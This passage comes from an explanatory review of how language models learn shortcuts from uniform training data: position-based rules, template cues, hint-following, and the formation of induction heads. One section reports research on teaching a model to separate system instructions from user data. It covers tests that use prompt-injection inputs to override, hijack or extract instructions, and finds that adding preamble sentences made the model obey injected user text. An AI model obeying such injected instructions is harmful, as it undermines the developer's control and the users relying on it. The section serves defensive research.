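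The shortcut can still raise benchmark scores. On two standard benchmarks where answers cluster near the beginning, models trained on examples with answers at the beginning did better than models trained on balanced data, averaging 0.491 against 0.357 on one of them. A developer who compared models only on these benchmarks would choose the less robust one.

### Telling instructions from data

Applications built on a language model usually join the developer's instructions (the *system text*) and the user's input (the *user text*) into a single sequence, with special marker tokens between them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tried to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat the system text as instructions and the user text purely as data. In one example, the system text asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical, and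 the user text is "What if humans could live forever?" The model should respond "Hypothetical" rather than answer the user's question.

The training set had about 2,300 examples and 50 different system instructions. The tests used inputs that try to override the system text. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model could not succeed by recognising familiar attacks. On four test sets, the original model responded correctly at most 10% of the time. After fine-tuning, it did so 33 to 90% of the time.

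However, the model was identifying instructions by the type of task rather than by role, so its output stayed largely the same when the researchers exchanged the system and user texts. For example, requests to check grammar or translate a text had regularly been system text, so the model followed them wherever they appeared. The researchers then added training examples with the two texts exchanged, so that task type no longer indicated which text contained the instructions. Results improved on all four test sets, but the model now relied on another shortcut.

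In the training data, the main instruction always came at the start of the system text, but real system texts often begin with general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant". When the researchers put such sentences before the main instruction, the model often followed the user text instead. The same sentences did less harm after the main instruction, even though they then separated it from the user text. This suggests that the failure depends on the instruction's distance from the start.

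The added sentences have a meaning of their own, however, so the researchers needed to change distance without changing content. They used a simple test in which the model should say only whether the user text contains a password, while the user text tries to make it output a different word. They compared three changes:

- *General sentences* before the main instruction.
- *Neutral filler* before it, such as line breaks.
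- *Shifted position numbers*, with no new text. The software gives the instruction's tokens higher position numbers, as if they came later.

Accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first few general sentences. With filler or shifted position numbers instead, the model gradually stopped treating the system text as an instruction as the distance grew. The shifted numbers are the clearest evidence that distance matters, because they change only the apparent position of the words. But distance is probably not the only cause, since the decline was more gradual without the general sentences. Those sentences are also instructions, and the model may follow whichever instruction comes first.

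Llama 3 uses rotary position encoding, but an attention head can still detect the start of the text by its distance from the first token. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models are very good at identifying the first tokens, whereas the marker tokens between roles are rare in pretraining data. If so, closeness to the start is what Hermann and colleagues call the more "available" feature, although the markers predict the roles just as well.

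### Adding examples or changing position numbers

The exchanged examples are a form of augmentation, which adds cases where a known shortcut fails. The researchers also added examples with general sentences before the main instruction to counter the position shortcut, and this helped too. But each addition addresses only a shortcut that someone has already found. Wang and colleagues expect an endless cycle of finding and fixing shortcuts, and their own experiment supports this, since one shortcut replaced another.

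Their alternative is to make the roles easier to tell apart. They leave a gap in the position numbers between system and user text. If the system text ends at position 8, the user text starts at 521 instead of 9, with a gap of 512. Within each part, the numbers still go up by one. These are the shares of correct responses on the four test sets, which come from the online games Gandalf and Tensor Trust:

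| Test set | Original training data | Exchanged examples added | Gap in position numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 33% | 72% | 37% |

Augmentation did better against the task-type shortcut on three test sets and equally well on the fourth. The gap was more useful against the position shortcut. Combining it with the exchanged examples worked better on every test set than adding general sentences to the training data. It reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary inputs, with password checks at 96 to 97% instead of 98%. Fine-tuning the marker tokens themselves made little difference.

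The gap is also a positional cue, but it is reliable because the software sets the position numbers according to each token's true role. A model might still learn the shortcut that everything more than 512 places from the start is user text, which would fail when the system text is longer.

Position still affects how newer models handle conflicting instructions. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models with up to 122 billion parameters, changing only how the instructions were delivered and not their wording. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that fell to 23 to 63%.

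The direction of the bias depends on the model. The Qwen 3 models were biased against instructions at the start of the system text, following them in only 6 to 17% of conflicts with later messages. Two gpt-oss models, whose training explicitly ranks system text above user text, followed them in 63% and 76% of conflicts. Laddha and colleagues did not examine the training data, so these results don't show whether a lack of variety caused either pattern.

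### Teaching models to ignore hints

Another way to repair a shortcut is *consistency training*, which trains the model to give the same answer with and without the cue. Researchers have used it against hints such as "I believe the answer is B", which models often follow even when they would otherwise have answered correctly. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) compares four versions of the method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One version matches the model's output with and without the cue, and the others match its internal vectors, its attention patterns, or how often it gives the hinted answer.

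All four reduced the influence of wrong hints of the kind used in training. On Gemma, the reduction ranged from about half to more than three-quarters. But correct hints lost about as much influence. The researchers tested this by adding either a correct or a wrong hint to questions that the models got wrong without one. The models followed both kinds more than half the time before consistency training and far less often afterwards.

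A model that ignores every hint satisfies the training objective perfectly. The training data included correct hints in 239 of 1,213 questions, but these examples did not penalize ignoring the hint. The output-matching version trains the model to give the same answer it gave without the hint. For Gemma, that answer disagreed with the correct hint in 144 of the 239 cases, so those examples trained the model to reject correct hints.

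It may also be unrealistic to expect a model to pick out the correct hints on such questions. The hint contains no evidence and the model's own answer is wrong, so the model has little basis for choosing unless it already partly knows the answer. Gupta and colleagues tried targets that account for the hint's correctness, but this mostly weakened the whole effect, and the models followed somewhat more of both the correct and the wrong hints.

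Every hint in training came before the question, and the repair was usually much less effective when a hint came after the answer options. The version that matches internal vectors was tested on hints that had originally influenced Llama about equally in both positions. Training removed 82% of the influence of wrong hints placed before the options and 17% of the influence of those placed after. In Llama, the version that matches how often the model gives the hinted answer depended much less on the hint's position.

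Training with hints in four different positions made the output-matching version work at the end of the prompt too, although in Llama it halved the effect at the start. The models did not get better at telling correct hints from wrong ones. When the position varies, a rule such as "ignore hints at the start" no longer fits all the training targets, but "ignore all hints" still does.

The model also kept using the attention heads that carry hints to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values without the hint corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. Consistency training seems to have weakened an existing mechanism without replacing it.

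A different training objective might do better. Gupta and colleagues point to work that used reinforcement learning to reward only correct answers, with hints that were right half the time. In this setup, a model fails half the time if it follows every hint and misses useful information if it ignores them all. Models trained this way kept their performance when the hint was right.

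## What this predicts for models trained on natural text

Fine-tuning data are often uniform, but a language model does most of its training on web pages, books and code, which vary far more. The experiments on small models suggest an argument about how such text should affect copying. It has four steps, and each of them could be wrong:

| Step | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| When a word recurs in natural text, the distance from its previous occurrence varies widely. | A count showing that a few distances account for most recurrences |
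| So no positional rule for copying is right often enough to become strong. | Heads in pretrained models that copy from a fixed place, and wrong answers taken from that place |
| So large models learn to copy by content. | Models trained on ordinary text that form no induction heads, or that copy just as well without them |
| Positional shortcuts survive only in uniform pockets, such as boilerplate, forms and machine-generated text. | Positional errors that are as common in varied prose as on forms |

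The best-supported claim is that large models copy by content. The claims about distances and pockets depend partly on features of the text that someone would have to count.

### How varied the distances are

The max-sum ratio of Kawata and colleagues measures how far one distance dominates, so a wide range of distances can still count as undiverse. The ratio also gives short distances extra weight, and these are probably common in natural text because writers tend to mention a person or place again soon after the first mention.

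A made-up example shows how much this matters. Let ℓ be the number of tokens between a repeated pair's two occurrences, and let it run from 1 to 1,000. If all distances are equally likely, the ratio is

1 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.13

If the probability is proportional to 1/ℓ instead, so that short distances are more common, the ratio is

1 ÷ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/1,000²) ≈ 0.61

By this measure, a thousand distances are less diverse than two, since an even mixture of distances 3 and 4 has a ratio of 0.57. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shortest distances, as the ratios for a range that starts at 10 show:

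| Distances | Probability | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | Equal | 0.13 |
| 1 to 1,000 | Proportional to 1/ℓ | 0.61 |
| 10 to 1,000 | Equal | 0.02 |
| 10 to 1,000 | Proportional to 1/ℓ | 0.10 |

These distributions are illustrative. A researcher could measure the real distribution by going through a corpus and recording, for every token that has already occurred in its document, how far back it last occurred.

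If we applied the theorem literally, even the lowest ratio in the table would be far above its threshold, which is roughly 1 divided by the number of triggers. Almost any token in ordinary text can be a trigger, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the ratio would have to be below about 0.00002. That would require more than 50,000 different distances. The theorem would therefore predict that models trained on natural text fail when a repeated pair appears in an unusual place.

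### Why the theorem does not carry over

Natural text breaks most of the theorem's assumptions, so that prediction isn't fair. The halfway rule works in the copying task because the two stretches of filler are equally long, but documents have no such symmetry. If "fox" appears at position 400, its previous occurrence could be at position 12 or 390, and the halfway rule would find the right token only by accident. Natural text is therefore full of counterexamples to the rule.

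Short distances get extra weight because the same symmetry makes every sequence with a short distance a short sequence. In a long document, a word can recur after three tokens at position 50 or at position 5,000, so short distances get no extra weight. The ratio is then the share of the most common distance. For distances from 1 to 1,000, that share is 0.1% if all distances are equally likely and 13% if the probability of distance ℓ is proportional to 1/ℓ.

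Most current models also encode relative position, so the natural alternative to the content-based rule is "go back a fixed number of places". If the probability that a token recurs after ℓ places is proportional to 1/ℓ, the best such rule would be wrong on 87% of recurrences, apart from chance matches.

The number of triggers probably also matters less. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described do not need a separate link for each trigger, so every repeated pair in the corpus can strengthen the same mechanism.

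The content-based rule is less reliable in natural text than in the copying task, where whatever followed the trigger the first time always follows it again. In natural text, "the cat" may come before "the dog", and copying what followed the first "the" would then wrongly predict "cat" instead of "dog". Both kinds of rule are unreliable in natural text, so what a model learns should depend on how unreliable each one is.

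### When induction heads form in ordinary text

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how reliable copying has to be before a model learns it. They varied two properties of the training data. *Frequency* is how often a token recurs, which gives the model a chance to copy what followed it earlier. *Reliability* is how often copying would be right. For example, if "fox lamp" has appeared, a second "fox" adds to the frequency, and a "lamp" right after it adds to the reliability.

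The researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and trained a two-layer model with 50 million parameters on each of 60 combinations. Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, even though the second dataset contained three times as many repeated pairs. The boundary roughly follows

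required reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

which gives 0.20 for a frequency of 0.5, 0.37 for 0.1 and 0.89 for 0.01.

Repetition alone wasn't sufficient. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats, no induction heads formed by the researchers' main measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. The filler in the copying task is also random in this way, and the three-layer model of Kawata and colleagues still learned to copy, so it is unclear what the models here lacked.

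Unaltered Common Crawl web text had enough repetition for induction heads to form unless the context was 16 tokens or shorter. They also failed to form when the researchers selected text so that only 30% of its segments contained a repeated pair. The models used the GPT-2 design, which has learned absolute position vectors and can therefore represent the halfway rule. Natural text still produced content-based copying in these models. But the experiments measured only induction heads, and the models may also have learned positional rules.

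The heads form very early in training. With B sequences of C tokens in each batch, they appear after about

574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens, and the formula holds for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 820 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions that large models train on.

A separate experiment agrees with this formula. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 127-million-parameter model with rotary encoding on English web text, in batches of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The formula gives 39 million tokens for that setting, and the model's induction heads formed after 15 to 30 million words, or roughly 21 to 42 million tokens.

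In the small copying task of Muşat and colleagues, the delay grew with the square of the sequence length. In natural text, however, the heads appeared after fewer training steps when contexts were longer. Aoyama and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of text in each step. Longer contexts also contain more repeated pairs, and more repetition led to stronger heads.

### Positional heads inside the copying mechanism

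Varied text leaves at least one positional rule intact, because content-based copying relies on it. Fittschen and colleagues found two heads in their English model that attend to the previous token. The queries and keys of these heads hardly change from one token to the next, so the heads attend almost purely by position. The fast-rotating parts of the rotary encoding make the attention score peak one token back. Removing those parts reduced one head's average attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.08.

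The model's four main induction heads have 84 to 88% of their query and key in the slow-rotating parts, which can match content over long distances. But these induction heads depend on positional heads that attend to the previous token. Switching off both previous-token heads reduced one induction head's attention to the right token from 0.70 to 0.01.

The rule "go back one place" is useful wherever a pair of tokens recurs. Varied text therefore strengthens this rule, which depends on the order of tokens within the pair, and weakens rules that depend on where the pair is in the document.

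This division of labour fits the pattern that Urrutia and colleagues found in pretrained language models, with positional heads mostly in early layers and symbolic ones in later layers. The balance also depends on where the relevant information is. When they gave Gemma 2 a list of 256 statements about people's favourite colours and asked about one of them, the model behaved mostly symbolically if the question was about the first statement, and more positionally as the relevant statement moved towards the end.

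Models can also use position to select the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models retrieve linked items, such as a person and the food they love, partly by their group's place in the list. They describe this as the prevailing explanation before their work, but their experiments also found two other signals. Position still dominated at the ends of long lists, which is evidence against the strong claim that large models copy only by content. Models may use position because natural text contains many tables and ordered lists in which an item's place is informative.

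### Copying to the right and to the left

If varied text taught models a general ability to look things up by content, they should be as good at finding the token before a given word as the token after it. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a string of up to 50 letters and digits, and the model had to return the character to the left or right of a given one.

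All the pretrained models were better at finding the character to the right than the one to the left, although in theory a transformer should learn both directions equally well. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on each task separately largely closed the gap, so the architecture is not the cause. The gap probably comes from pretraining, because predicting the next token of ordinary text often rewards finding what followed a word and rarely rewards finding what preceded it.

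The models' copying errors also suggest that they copy by matching content. Veitsman and colleagues had them copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomised Latin filler text. Almost all errors began at ambiguous tokens, which were followed by different tokens in different places. An induction head finds several matches for such a token and can continue from the wrong one, whereas a model that copied by position would have no special trouble there. Ambiguous tokens are common in filler text with a small vocabulary, so some of the pattern could be chance.

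Fine-tuning did not remove every weakness. After GPT-2 was trained on strings of up to 100 tokens, it was tested on strings twice as long. It could still find the neighbour of a repeated token's first occurrence, but it got worse at finding the neighbour of the last occurrence, a task that requires both content and order.

### Whether models depend on their induction heads

The presence of an induction head doesn't show that the model needs it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen these heads by adding copying exercises to natural text. Forward exercises repeated a string of 20 random tokens after a space, backward exercises repeated it in reverse, and a mixed version used both. Exercises came before about half of the natural passages at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size had the same computing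 budget, so the exercises displaced some natural text.

In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the earliest and strongest ones. The exercises did not reliably improve *in-context learning*, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. The 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple tasks such as capitalising a word. At every size, the models trained without the exercises also predicted natural text better.

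The researchers then switched off the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer. The table shows how much scores on the simple tasks changed, with a comparison in which they switched off the same number of random heads:

| Model size | Natural text only | Forward exercises | Backward exercises | Mixed exercises | Natural text only, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | −4.9% | −5.3% | −19.2% | +17.0% |
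| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −10.3% | −8.3% | −12.5% | −4.2% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% | −12.9% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The models trained only on natural text depended most on their induction heads, which supports the view that models learn content-based copying from ordinary text. But they kept around four-fifths of their score without their strongest induction heads, so other heads or mechanisms must be able to produce much of their performance. The measurements are also noisy, since switching off random heads improved the smallest model's score by 17%.

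Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produce several redundant heads, so that losing a few does less harm. The exercises may also have taught a positional shortcut. Because every string has 20 tokens, the correct next token in a forward exercise is always 20 places back. A head that copies from that distance gets every such exercise right but is of little use in natural text. Training on strings of varying length would rule out this shortcut and show whether it contributed to the result.

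Fittschen and colleagues found a clearer but temporary benefit from induction heads. They trained a model on 100 million words of English, replaced its token embeddings and output layer with random ones, and trained it again on different English text. After 30 million more words, its *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error, was 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that had started from random parameters. Transferring only the first layer and six of the copying heads into a model with otherwise random parameters produced 79% of that gain. A hand-built version of the mechanism, which contained no knowledge of English, produced the full gain.

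By 300 million words, the advantage had shrunk to about 1%, because models that start from random parameters soon form induction heads of their own. Aoyama and colleagues also found that changing the batch size so that the heads formed earlier improved the final model only up to a point.

Fittschen and colleagues first trained models on only 1 million words of English, German or Turkish. After 100 million more words, these models were still 6 to 13% worse than models that had started from random parameters. The cause could be a shortcut learned from the small first dataset, but the experiment does not test this and the researchers leave the question open.

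### What repeated templates teach

Repeated patterns in text cause many of the shortcuts studied in this field, but models also learn useful skills from them. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". These pairs resemble a prompt that gives a few examples of a task, so models might learn to use such prompts from them.

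To find pairs of phrases that probably shared a pattern, the researchers gave a pretrained model one small training step on earlier phrases in a passage and checked whether a later phrase became easier to predict. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each pair with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text. Accuracy on in-context learning tasks, such as turning "fly" into "flew", fell by 51% relative to models trained on the original text. When they replaced the same number of tokens at random places, it fell by only 2%.

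The fall persisted when exact repetitions were excluded, so the benefit isn't limited to the kind of copying that an induction head does. The two phrases were 343 tokens apart on average, which suggests that useful repetition often spans long distances, though the average doesn't show how evenly those distances are spread.

The method probably overstates how much in-context learning depends on these phrases. Replacing the last token removes a helpful example and also creates a counterexample, since a familiar pattern with a random ending teaches the model not to rely on such patterns. In the terms of Aoyama and colleagues, the change lowers reliability. Chen and colleagues chose replacement because their models could already learn from context and would have kept that ability if the phrases had merely been missing.

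Fittschen and colleagues found that a model can learn to copy from sentence templates alone, without the words that fill them. They replaced every word of an English corpus with its part of speech, such as "noun" or "verb", and trained a model on the resulting text. The model formed induction heads, which gave it a head start when it later trained on real English. Another model, trained first on an artificial language of matching brackets, formed no induction heads in that first round and had a smaller head start.

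Whether a model learns a skill or a shortcut from a template may depend on where the template recurs. In the mortality example, the frame appears twice in one passage with different years, and other passages have other frames. A model can't memorise one answer for each frame, so it benefits from learning to compare the phrases in the passage. In the fine-tuning data of Shaib and colleagues, each kind of fact had the same grammatical pattern throughout, so a model could tell from the pattern alone what kind of answer to give. Training text that repeats a template within a document but varies templates between documents may therefore help models learn to use context.

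### Uniform pockets

Some web text, such as invoices, product pages and legal notices, repeats the same template across millions of documents. Removing duplicates does not necessarily solve this, because two invoices from the same company differ in their names and amounts. Machine-generated text can have the same problem if a developer produces many documents from one prompt. To measure how much of a corpus has this problem, researchers would need to count shared templates as well as repeated passages, and check whether the important item in each template always appears in the same place.

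Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, shows what can happen when a corpus consists entirely of such text. Cacioli tested whether small transformers learn, as young children do, that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. The artificial training text consisted of invented words in a few fixed frames, as in "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" names the shape of all blickets and the next two words name a colour and a texture.

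In one version, some categories had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape, and their sentences had a distinctive frame. The models chose the right texture 98 to 100% of the time when the prompt included that frame, but 14 to 24% of the time when it included only the noun. Guessing would give 50%. The models seem to have relied on the frame as a template cue. They may also have chosen shape words by default, which would explain why they did worse than guessing.

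The study's main result is harder to interpret. The models scored 50 to 52% when choosing between two shapes for a noun they had never seen, but nothing in the training text or the prompt indicated which shape was right, so even a perfect learner could only have guessed. In another test, the prompt included one example sentence about the new noun. This made the right shape more likely, but it helped just as much when the question was about a different new noun. Training had never adjusted the new nouns' embeddings, so the models represented these nouns almost identically and could hardly have told them apart.

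Cacioli points out that the low variety of the templates may have caused the reliance on frames, and that models trained on richer text might not behave this way. The experiment is therefore an example of a uniform pocket and does not test models trained on natural text.

A shortcut learned from a small part of the training data may still affect prompts outside it. A model can learn one rule for forms and another for prose, since attention can respond to labels and layout as well as to words. The shortcut would then do no harm in ordinary prose but could reappear whenever a prompt looked like a form. Similarly, when Murray and colleagues rewrote logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, the model gave much shorter and less accurate answers. The harm from a shortcut may therefore depend less on how much of the training data teaches it than on how often users' prompts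 resemble that data.
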